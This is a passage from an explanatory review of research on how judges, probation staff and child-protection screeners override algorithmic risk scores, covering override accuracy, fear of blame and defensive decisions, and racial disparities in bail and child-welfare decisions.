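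Stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

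Weaker judges also reacted to events that had almost no bearing on the next defendant. After they heard a case in which someone else had been released and then arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the following four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

Stronger judges may owe part of their advantage to how they handled the people they released, as well as to better prediction. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, while weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, it explains part of the stronger judges' advantage, and an algorithm that only ranks defendants by risk cannot reproduce that part.

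Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. The differences between judges are therefore mostly not due to luck, and a court could in principle use track records to decide which judges may override scores.

### Leniency in Virginia

A sentencing judge has to consider more than risk, which makes it harder to say when an override is a mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a score that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies. The score used facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record to predict whether a person would be convicted of a new felony within three years. The state set a cut-off to pick out the lowest-risk quarter. If a defendant scored below it, a ticked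 box on the judge's worksheet recommended "diversion", which usually meant probation instead of jail, or a short jail term instead of prison. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

Judges gave some weight to the recommendation to divert defendants from jail or prison. Defendants who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so the recommendation almost certainly caused the difference. But judges diverted only 44 percent of the people recommended for diversion.

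Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after Virginia introduced the score. The overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants did not change, because shorter sentences for low scorers offset longer ones for high scorers. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend.

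To find out why, Stevenson and Doleac looked at who received a decision that departed from the recommendation. Judges might have known something about risk that the score had missed. To test this, the researchers built their own risk model from fuller criminal records and checked whether judges were more lenient towards people whom that model rated safer. They found no sign of this. Judges might still have had information that appears in no record, but any use they made of it did not reduce reoffending enough for the researchers to detect.

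Age did predict the departures. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. This was true even among defendants who scored too high to be recommended for diversion, though judges diverted only 16 percent of them. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people.

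Young people reoffend more than older people, and the judges probably knew it. But American courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are more impulsive, more easily led and likely to grow out of crime. The judges seem to have accepted the prediction but not the sentence that went with it, so counting reoffences cannot show that they were wrong.

Judges' discretion made a large difference to young defendants. After judges began receiving the score, the chance that a defendant under 23 would go to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

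That lost reduction matters, and mercy towards the young explains only part of what the judges did. They refused diversion to more than half of the people with the lowest risk scores, many of whom were older. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor has agreed with the defence, so prosecutors also had a large part in these departures.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial, and that earlier bail researchers mistook this reluctance for bad prediction. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues partly tests this, because they repeated their comparison within groups of defendants, including age groups. A judge who was merely lenient towards the young should do as well as the algorithm when choosing among young defendants. But in every group they examined, at least 74 percent of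 judges did worse than the algorithm, so leniency may explain some of the gap but not most of it.

### Probation and prison staff

Many correctional services use the Level of Service inventories, a family of questionnaires that score a person's criminal history, family circumstances, friends, attitudes and other factors. Staff can override the result, for example to lower the risk level of a high scorer who is physically incapacitated.

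*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) analysed the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff had overridden the risk level in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Wormith received royalties from one of the Level of Service inventories, but researchers with no declared conflict of interest have reached similar conclusions.

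In *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) studied 597 young people in Quebec whom staff had assessed with the YLS/CMI, the youth version of the tool. Staff changed the risk level in 32.5 percent of cases, raising it in 30.3 percent and lowering it in about 2 percent. The overrides did not improve prediction. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, and Wormith and two colleagues (2012) had already found that overrides made the adult version less accurate. Federal probation figures from the United States are consistent with these findings.

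Parent and colleagues also found that staff were more likely to raise the risk level of young people who had high scores for criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes. The questionnaire already counts all four, so staff were probably mistakenly counting the same facts twice, as federal officers did with substance abuse.

One weakness of these studies is that an override can change the outcome it predicts. A higher risk level usually brings closer supervision. If that supervision prevents a crime, a useful override looks like a mistake, because the person whom staff called dangerous did not reoffend. Supervision can also make an override look more accurate than it was, because an officer who watches someone closely will notice more offences. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of risk levels can't separate these effects. If services assigned people to officers more or less at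 random, as the bail court did with judges, researchers could at least compare officers who had similar caseloads.

In one encouraging study cited in the Ulster article, staff improved prediction when they lowered the risk level of certain sex offenders, although they made it worse when they raised the level of others. The article suggests that the downward overrides reflected genuine exceptions such as terminal illness. That explanation is plausible. In Ontario, staff made about 16 upward overrides for every downward one, and people may reserve such a rare step for cases where they have a decisive fact. But the improvement comes from one study of one kind of offender, and it doesn't show that staff would do as well if they lowered levels more often.

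### Child protection workers

The worst result for overrides came from California's family risk assessment. According to the Ulster article, Johnson found that when workers changed the assessed risk level, its accuracy fell to that of chance, "a complete absence of predictive validity".

Part of Johnson's finding could be a product of how the AUC is calculated. California's policy overrides now move every listed case to "very high", and when every family in a group has the same level, the AUC is 0.5. A discretionary override that raises each family by one step leaves their order almost unchanged. The finding is therefore strong evidence against workers' own judgment only to the extent that it comes from discretionary overrides. If policy overrides produced most of it, the fault lies with a rule that gave many different families the same label.

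A software fault in Allegheny County created an unplanned test of how staff respond when a score is wrong. For a time after the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) began in August 2016, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some scores as if events in a family's past had never happened. The county found the fault, fixed it and made it public. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals that staff could choose whether to investigate, and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory screen-in" label that the county then used.

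Staff screened in 66 percent of all reports that carried the label and 57 percent of those that carried it only because of the fault. The true gap is wider than nine points, because the 66 percent includes the mistaken labels. Even so, staff investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those investigations were probably justified anyway, since the county screened in about 45 percent of all such reports, but the label may well have influenced staff in others.

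Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate the report regardless of the displayed score, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

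The investigations supported these choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but only 15 percent of the others. The county does not show investigators the score, so they were not simply repeating the screeners' view of it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for this success. Screeners could still open the original records, so they could see a mother's earlier contact with the agency even when the software had counted it as zero. They also heard the caller's account, which the software did not use. And they had done the job before the AFST existed, so they knew how to read a family's history without a score.

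The AFST gave a score with no explanation. If the screen had listed the facts behind the score, staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which, because they were studying past decisions and could not change what the screen showed.

The study is also limited as evidence for overrides in general, because its measure of a correct decision is mainly the recalculated score, not what later happened to the child. It shows that staff stayed close to what a working algorithm would have recommended, but not that they could improve on one. Some of the mismatches also did not come from the fault. As a case develops, the county may learn that a different adult was responsible, and a score recalculated later will include that information. A screener who heard about this adult on the phone knew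 something that was not yet in the database. That is a real advantage of talking to callers, but it is different from detecting a software error.

Spotting a wrong input is easier than predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date, the task at which most bail judges failed, because a professional can check the input against the person's record. Professionals are therefore likely to add most when they check whether the facts behind a score are true and complete, and least when they have the same facts and weigh them differently.

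Professionals can be better at correcting errors in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but in violent cases they were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff readily caught scores that were too low but made little allowance for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

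The hotline staff's skill may also fade. Screeners hired since August 2016 have never done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether these screeners would catch a similar fault, and suggest these screeners may need training in reading the original records.

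## Does fear of blame push overrides towards caution?

When staff override a risk score, they usually raise it, as they did in about 94 percent of overrides in Ontario. One explanation is that they fear blame. If a supervisor closes a report and the child later dies, reporters and inquiries will want to know why, whereas few people outside the family will hear of a needless investigation. Some officials admit to making defensive overrides, which are made for protection from blame rather than because the evidence supports them, but nobody has shown what share of upward overrides are defensive.

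### How blame lowers the threshold

Let F be the loss from a needless intervention, M the loss from a missed harm, and p the probability of harm. If intervening prevents the harm, it is a mistake only when no harm would have occurred, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. The expected loss from doing nothing is p × M. The two are equal when p = F/(F + M), and above that threshold intervening has the lower expected loss.

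Suppose the public considers a missed harm four times as bad as a needless investigation. With F = 1 and M = 4, the threshold for investigating is 1/5, or 20 percent. A hotline worker cares about the child as much as the public does, but also expects to be blamed personally if a closed case ends in harm. If that blame adds 15 to M, raising it to 19, the worker's threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent.

For a family with a 10 percent risk, the public's weights give an expected loss of 0.4 for closing the report and 0.9 for investigating, so the agency should close it. For the worker, the expected loss is 1.9 for closing and still 0.9 for investigating. If the agency has set its default at the public's threshold, the worker will override it upward even though they agree that the risk is 10 percent. Blame changes the decision only for families with a risk between 5 and 20 percent.

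Blame has this effect because it falls mostly on one kind of error. However, Saxena and Guha (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that child welfare agencies in the United States are severely criticized both for harming children by removing them and for failing to remove children who then suffer abuse. If a needless intervention also brought blame, raising the worker's F from 1 to 4.75, the threshold would return to 20 percent. But needless interventions are often harder to detect, because nobody learns what would have happened without them.

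### When the score offers cover

Blame can also depend on what the score recommended. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss, D, from a mistake that went against the recommendation. The loss could come from an audit or a public backlash, or the person might simply feel such mistakes more keenly. If the recommendation is to intervene, D adds to the loss from a missed harm, M, and the threshold for intervening falls to F/(F + M + D). If the recommendation is to leave the case alone, D adds to the loss from a needless intervention, F, and the threshold rises to (F + D)/(F + D + M).

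Both changes make people follow the score more closely, so this model predicts fewer overrides in either direction. In the hotline example, a D of just over 1.1 for going against a recommendation to close would raise the worker's threshold above 10 percent, so the worker would close the report. Frequent upward overrides therefore suggest that the score gives staff too little protection from blame to offset their fear of missing a harm, or that staff have some other reason for caution.

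Greater obedience has a drawback, because a judge who knows something reassuring about a defendant may be afraid to act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should make recommendations less often if people are reluctant to override them, and should make none when its prediction is uncertain. Allegheny County does something similar by setting no default for most referrals, although its staff still see a score. McLaughlin and Spiess's conclusions follow from their model's assumptions, and they did not measure whether real judges or caseworkers feel this reluctance.

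A change in Kentucky law came closer to a test. Judges there set bail in a phone call of a few minutes, in which a pretrial officer could tell them whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It did not change how officers calculated risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

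In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended release without money bail, with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31 percent by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. But the law had also made it compulsory to discuss risk levels, which judges had previously considered in only about 80 percent of cases by Albright's estimate. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright looked at defendants just either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. For these marginal cases, the recommendation alone added 4.6 to 6.2 points to a base of 16 percent, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

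If a recommendation only conveyed information about risk, it should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, for people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and a judge hardly needed a score to see that they were low risk. Albright attributes the rise to reduced liability, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. In the formula, M falls and the threshold for a harsh decision rises.

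The Kentucky results fit fear of blame but do not show that it motivated the judges. They may have respected the legislature's wishes, or wanted to avoid the small trouble of giving a reason. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with lower liability, and offers anecdotes in support. For example, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Angelova and colleagues found that bail decisions were harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, and Albright suggests that blame could explain this too.

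### What officials say about their motives

The most direct evidence comes from people who explained their own overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, where officers can override a score's recommendation before it reaches the judge. One officer described recommending against bail in rape cases even when the computer recommended release, and leaving the judge to disagree, so that "it can't come back on pretrial". Another would not recommend bail for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", but acknowledged that these defendants often had no criminal record.

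These overrides are defensive by the officers' own account. The interviews establish that the motive exists, but not how common it is. Official counts of overrides would not settle that either. Virginia tells officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations, but they can get around the limit by describing aggravating circumstances to the court without recording an override.

In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, meaning that they had passed over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that protected themselves. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17 percent reported five or more. The questions covered motive, but the answers relied on managers' willingness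 to admit to it, and the survey did not concern risk scores.

Managers reported more defensive decisions if their team responded to mistakes by looking for someone to blame. That correlation could arise because defensive people create such teams, but a later experiment makes a causal link more plausible. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gave 315 managers invented workplace scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when a team lacked psychological safety (the shared belief that people can admit mistakes without punishment) and its leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader compensated for the lack of psychological safety.

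### After a child's death

A much-cited example of the effect of fear of blame comes from English child protection. Peter Connelly, a toddler known in the press as Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, and the case became national news in November 2008. Councils' applications to take children into care or place them under supervision then rose steeply. According to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*, there were 367 in June 2008, 592 in November, 716 in December and 739 the following March.

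Starting from June exaggerates the rise. Macleod, Hart and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders* that a new court procedure took effect in April 2008, and applications fell by 26 percent that quarter. London, where boroughs had already piloted the procedure, had no dip. Applications were also recovering by the summer, before the publicity. But the increase went well beyond a recovery. Guy, Blessington and Green (2012) report in *Three weeks in November... three years on* that annual applications grew from 6,323 in 2007–08 to 10,218 in 2011–12.

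If councils had been acting mainly to protect themselves, we would expect them to have brought many weak cases. Guy and colleagues asked guardians, the social workers who represent children in these proceedings, about applications from November 2011. The guardians considered 4.1 percent premature and 28.8 percent late, compared with 2.4 percent and 43.9 percent in an earlier survey about applications from November 2008. By this measure, councils had been waiting too long and were correcting themselves. But when guardians wrote about why applications kept rising, 47.9 percent of their answers mentioned the Connelly case, and some guardians attributed the rise to greater risk aversion.

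The guardians are imperfect judges of this, because they worked in the same climate as the councils and may have come to prefer early action for the same reasons. The earlier survey also had a response rate of only about 20 percent. Macleod and colleagues found no evidence of inappropriate applications. Their interviewees described "defensive practice", but always in some other team, council or agency. The trend also varied widely between councils. According to the Ulster article, applications fell by a third in Haringey itself between 2009 and 2017 and rose more than fivefold in Sunderland. The English rise could therefore reflect fear of blame, honest correction or both. It is not direct evidence about overrides, because councils were not departing from a score.

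Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, searched the archives of 108 local American newspapers and identified 60 episodes between 1999 and 2019 in which a child's death received unusually heavy coverage. Over the next two years, the rate at which agencies removed children under ten from home for the first time rose by 19 percent. Heath found no detectable response to less publicised deaths. A death can reveal a weakness in an agency's practice even without press coverage, so agencies seem to have reacted more to scrutiny than to information.

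Scrutiny can improve decisions as well as frighten people. Removals rose most among the 10 percent of children with the highest predicted risk and did not rise among the 40 percent with the lowest. Hospital admissions for injuries and other conditions linked to maltreatment fell among children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Heath takes these results as a sign that agencies chose sensibly, although the gap between Black and white removal rates widened. But fear could produce much the same pattern. A worker whose threshold for acting drops from a 20 percent risk to 5 percent will act on more families between those two figures, but not on families with a 1 percent risk. Whether children benefit depends on whether the old threshold was too high.

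### Other reasons to raise a risk level

Some upward overrides don't reflect the motives of the person who makes them, because the rules either require them, as California's policy overrides do, or allow only upward ones, as VioGén's protocol does. Under such rules, most overrides will be upward even if no officer fears blame. Whoever wrote the rules may have feared it instead, since agencies, like officers, can protect themselves from blame.

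Staff may also know something alarming that the score leaves out, such as a threat that a caller has just described. This could explain why upward overrides are so much more common, but only if staff learn alarming facts more often than reassuring ones. They probably do at a hotline, where people call to report harm.

Others sincerely put more weight on safety. One of the Virginia officers Riley interviewed would override a recommendation to release a homeless daily heroin user for fear that the person would die. The Virginia score predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so the officer was guarding against a different harm. A hotline worker who considers a missed harm 19 times as bad as a needless investigation would want to investigate whenever the chance of harm is above 5 percent, even with no fear of blame.

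The formula gives the same answer for that worker and for one who fears blame, so an agency cannot tell them apart from their decisions alone. It could learn more by asking staff to write down their own risk estimate before choosing an action. If a worker writes 10 percent and still investigates, the override did not come from disagreement with the prediction. To separate fear from values, the agency would then have to change who takes the blame and see whether decisions change. Kentucky did roughly that, although judges could also see from its law what the legislature wanted.

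### What sharing does to blame

If fear makes people too cautious, sharing the decision might free them to lower a risk level. The Ulster article gives this as one reason for its proposal to involve parents and other parties in overrides. It does not test the idea, but the formula shows how it could work. Suppose three people share the hotline worker's 15 units of blame equally, and each still cares about the child as much as before. For each of them, M is 4 + 5 = 9 and the threshold is 10 percent, so the choice about the family at 10 percent is evenly balanced. With five people, M is 7 and the threshold is 12.5 percent, so they close the report. Adding more people raises the threshold further, but never above the public's 20 percent.

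This works only if each person's blame shrinks when more people are involved. If an inquiry would blame each of the five as severely as it would have blamed one person alone, each keeps a threshold of 5 percent.

The opposing argument is that people who share a decision may each leave the work to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose the effort of reading a family's original file counts as 0.3, and the errors it prevents count as 0.9 on average. A person who is solely responsible will read it. If five people each feel a fifth of the responsibility, each weighs a benefit of 0.18 against an effort of 0.3, and nobody reads it. That would be a serious loss, because professionals seem to contribute most when they check the facts behind a score.

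Some evidence suggests that backing from above makes people less cautious. If Albright's explanation is right, Kentucky's judges became more lenient because the legislature had taken on part of the responsibility. In one English council that Macleod and colleagues studied, the number of children on protection plans fell after an audit, and interviewees thought the audit had reassured staff that managers would support them. In both cases an institution gave its backing in advance, and a colleague's agreement may not offer the same protection.

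There is also evidence that people pass responsibility to others. The Virginia officer who recommended against bail in rape cases expected the judge to take responsibility for any release. But a judge who receives that recommendation has to go against it to release the defendant, which by McLaughlin and Spiess's reasoning gives the judge more to lose from a release too. Both then have a reason to be cautious. One pretrial agency in Riley's study printed a disclaimer on its reports that the computed recommendation was not the opinion of anyone who worked there. In England, some schools, health services and other partner agencies became keener to pass responsibility to councils after the Connelly publicity. One interviewee said that more than half of the referrals immediately afterwards fell below the council's threshold for an assessment.

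Sharing blame changes the threshold at which people act, but people who share responsibility for the work also check less carefully. An agency could try to ease the fear of blame without losing that care by promising to defend staff who make a properly reasoned override, whatever the outcome, while making one named person answerable for checking the facts. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

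The agency would also have to be careful about what it reviewed. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 220 people identified blurred images and could then switch to an AI system's answer. Their bonus depended only on accuracy. Half of them knew that a researcher would discuss their use of the AI with them in a short video call. This group switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They had no harm to answer for, and only a stranger's opinion of them was at stake. A supervisor who reviews how often each worker agrees with the score, instead of whether the worker's reasons were sound, could therefore make decisions worse.

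## Do overrides treat some groups worse than others?

Two studies of Allegheny County's AFST suggest that hotline staff and a score together can produce a smaller gap between Black and white children than either does separately. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff who had the score with the score acting alone, and found that staff reduced the gap. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared staff who had the score with staff who didn't, and found that the score reduced the gap. These findings can both be right because the studies used different baselines.

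Overrides can also widen disparities between groups. In Kentucky, judges who had a risk score made more unequal bail decisions than judges had made before, and more unequal decisions than they would have made by following the score's recommendations.

### How overrides widened a gap in Kentucky

Kentucky's 2011 recommendation against money bail applied to low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of every race, but Albright (2019) found that the racial gap in bail decisions for these defendants grew. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) summarise two reasons in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*: judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and judges in counties with larger white populations followed it more often. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges also overrode it more often for low-risk Black defendants.

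According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky's moderate level covered scores from 6 to 13 out of 24. If Black defendants at that level tended to have higher scores than white ones, we would expect even judges who ignored race to override the two groups' scores at somewhat different rates. Albright compared defendants with similar risk, which makes this explanation less likely, although judges may have known things about a defendant that the score left out.

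Differences between counties in how often judges follow the recommendation can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges follow the recommendation in 80 percent of cases in county A and 50 percent in county B. Of 100 Black defendants, 30 appear in county A and 70 in county B. Of 100 white defendants, 80 appear in county A and 20 in county B. Judges then follow the recommendation for 59 of the Black defendants (24 + 35) and 74 of the white defendants (64 + 10). Someone who reviewed only one judge's or one county's overrides would find no unequal treatment.

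Riley suggests that in other places, too, pretrial overrides may more often favour white defendants and count against Black and Latino ones. Experiments give some support to this concern. Cheng and Chouldechova describe one by Green and Chen (2019), who asked people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour using a pretrial score. The participants predicted less accurately than the score and could not judge how accurate either they or the score were. They also gave Black defendants higher risk predictions than white ones, partly because they responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. However, the participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect any defendant's freedom.

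Treatment can also differ by income. Skeem and colleagues (2020) found that seeing a risk assessment led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. This finding is about how judges used a score rather than about overrides. If judges take a high score more seriously for some defendants than for others, counting overrides may not reveal it.

### Compared with the score alone

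Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Allegheny County between August 2016 and May 2018 if the AFST had decided every report that staff were free to investigate or close. Under their rule, the county would have investigated only children with scores of 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff actually made.

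The county then told the researchers that their data had problems, including errors in the numbers identifying each child, and supplied a better dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures, with the gap in percentage points.

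| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, August 2016 to May 2018 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff without a score, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the score, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The hypothetical rule would have investigated 58 percent of all children, well above the share that staff investigated, so the choice of cut-off could account for part of the difference. But a much stricter rule, investigating only children whose scores were high enough for the "mandatory screen-in" label, would also have produced a wider gap than staff did. It would have investigated 32.5 percent of the Black children and 20.8 percent of the white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

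The smaller gap shows that staff exercised independent judgment, but not that their judgment was good or that they recognised and corrected the score's bias. Random disagreement with the score would also have narrowed the gap. If staff had reversed a random 30 percent of the rule's decisions, they would have investigated 57.2 percent of Black children (70 percent of the 67.9 percent above the cut-off, plus 30 percent of the 32.1 percent below it) and 50 percent of white children. The gap would have fallen from 17.9 percentage points to 7.2, almost exactly what staff achieved. In the original data, staff departed from the rule even more often, for more than a third of children.

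Cheng and colleagues compared the accuracy of the score alone with that of staff. They counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months, and a closure as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the score was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

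Most of these departures were also not strictly overrides, because most reports had no default to override. In a later paper on the same hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no difference between racial or socioeconomic groups in how often staff overrode the score. They agreed that staff using the score produced much smaller disparities than the score alone would have, and attributed this to staff also relying on other information.

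Staff gave a similar account when Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Nine of the 13 said the AFST scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies. The county's database records a family's use of public clinics but not of private therapy. Black families tend to be poorer and to have more such records, so staff who discounted the records would have narrowed the racial gap whether or not they were thinking about race.

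In one case the researchers watched, the AFST gave a score of 20 to a family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. That is a sensible reason not to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the prediction was wrong.

Five screeners said they considered a family's race to account for biased reporting, but a supervisor described the narrower gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". The researchers had shown staff the figures before asking them to explain decisions made three to five years earlier, so their answers are better evidence of how they think about the score than of what narrowed the gap.

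Cheng and Chouldechova also found that at most score levels, staff investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children with the same score. They could account for the difference by adjusting for other features of the reports and for the software fault that had distorted some scores. But such an adjustment can hide bias. If callers make more allegations against Black parents for the same behaviour, a screener who counts allegations will investigate Black families more often, and adjusting for the number of allegations will make the difference look justified.

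### Compared with people alone

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the racial gap changed when staff began using the score. The county never proposed to let the AFST decide by itself, and they dismiss that comparison as "purely theoretical". Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the answer because they led the development of the AFST under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company.

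The study's main analysis covers 79,725 referrals between 2010 and September 2019 that staff could choose to investigate or close. Before the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with similar allegations, children and recalculated scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool was introduced and 3.1 points smaller afterward.

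These estimates attribute the change to the AFST, which is reasonable only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The county could have adopted another policy in 2016 that affected Black and white families differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before the AFST, and found that the change was concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65 percent. Most of these referrals had a default of investigation, so any other explanation would have to explain why the gap changed more in the group the default was meant to affect.

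The estimate for removals uses reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score, as a comparison group. Relative to these reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A simpler comparison without the abuse reports gave a more precise estimate, a fall of 1.9 points.

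Investigators never see the score, so it could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The AFST seems to have led to visits to more of the high-risk white families whom staff had previously passed over. The proportion of white referrals that staff closed but that ended in a removal within six months fell by 22 percent, compared with 11 percent for Black referrals.

A score with a large racial gap can make people's decisions more equal. In an invented example, 50 of 100 Black families and 30 of 100 white families have high scores, so investigating exactly the high scorers would produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Without the score, staff investigate 80 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 70 percent of the high-scoring white families and 20 percent of everyone else. That makes 50 Black families and 35 white families, a gap of 15 points. A default of investigating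 high scorers then raises the rate for high-scoring white families to 80 percent. Staff now investigate 38 white families and still 50 Black families, so the gap falls to 12 points. It falls because staff treat high scorers more consistently, and it stays below the score's 20 points because they also use other information.

In this example no Black family avoids an investigation. Equality comes from investigating more white families, which helps children who need protection but harms families who didn't need to be investigated. In Allegheny County, high-risk investigations that did not lead to a removal within six months became more common for both races. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits of finding more children in danger, and of fewer unnecessary investigations at lower scores, outweigh this harm. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on how much harm an unnecessary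 investigation does, which they did not measure.

It is less certain that the overall gap narrowed for good. Rittenhouse and colleagues' year-by-year plot shows that the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, though not to its earlier size. The reduction among high-risk referrals lasted. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after the county introduced the AFST, and the corrected figures in the table show a fall of only 0.7 points. The results may differ partly because the table counts children over about three years, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals over nearly ten. The evidence is strongest for a narrower gap among high-risk families, and none of the three analyses found that the AFST widened the gap between Black and white families.

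That result may depend on the default, and Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that a score without one could have a different effect. However, *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial with teams by Grimon and Mills, found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

Whether a default is lenient or strict also determines who loses when people override it unequally. Kentucky's default was lenient, so each override meant harsher treatment for a defendant, and judges overrode it more often for Black defendants. Allegheny's high-risk default is strict, so an override spares a family an investigation, and white families would gain an unfair advantage if supervisors overrode it more often for them. An agency that allowed only upward overrides would stop staff from using overrides to favor some groups, but staff could still use them to treat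 some groups more harshly.

### Can a colleague correct the bias?

Requiring a second person to approve overrides may limit the effect of one person's bias. Cheng and colleagues suspect that review by a screener and a supervisor, and informal discussion in the office, helped limit individual prejudice at the hotline. But they think "having more eyes on a report is unlikely to curb" biases built into staff training or the agency's procedures. A supervisor who learned the job in the same office and reads the same records will probably make the same assumptions as the screener.

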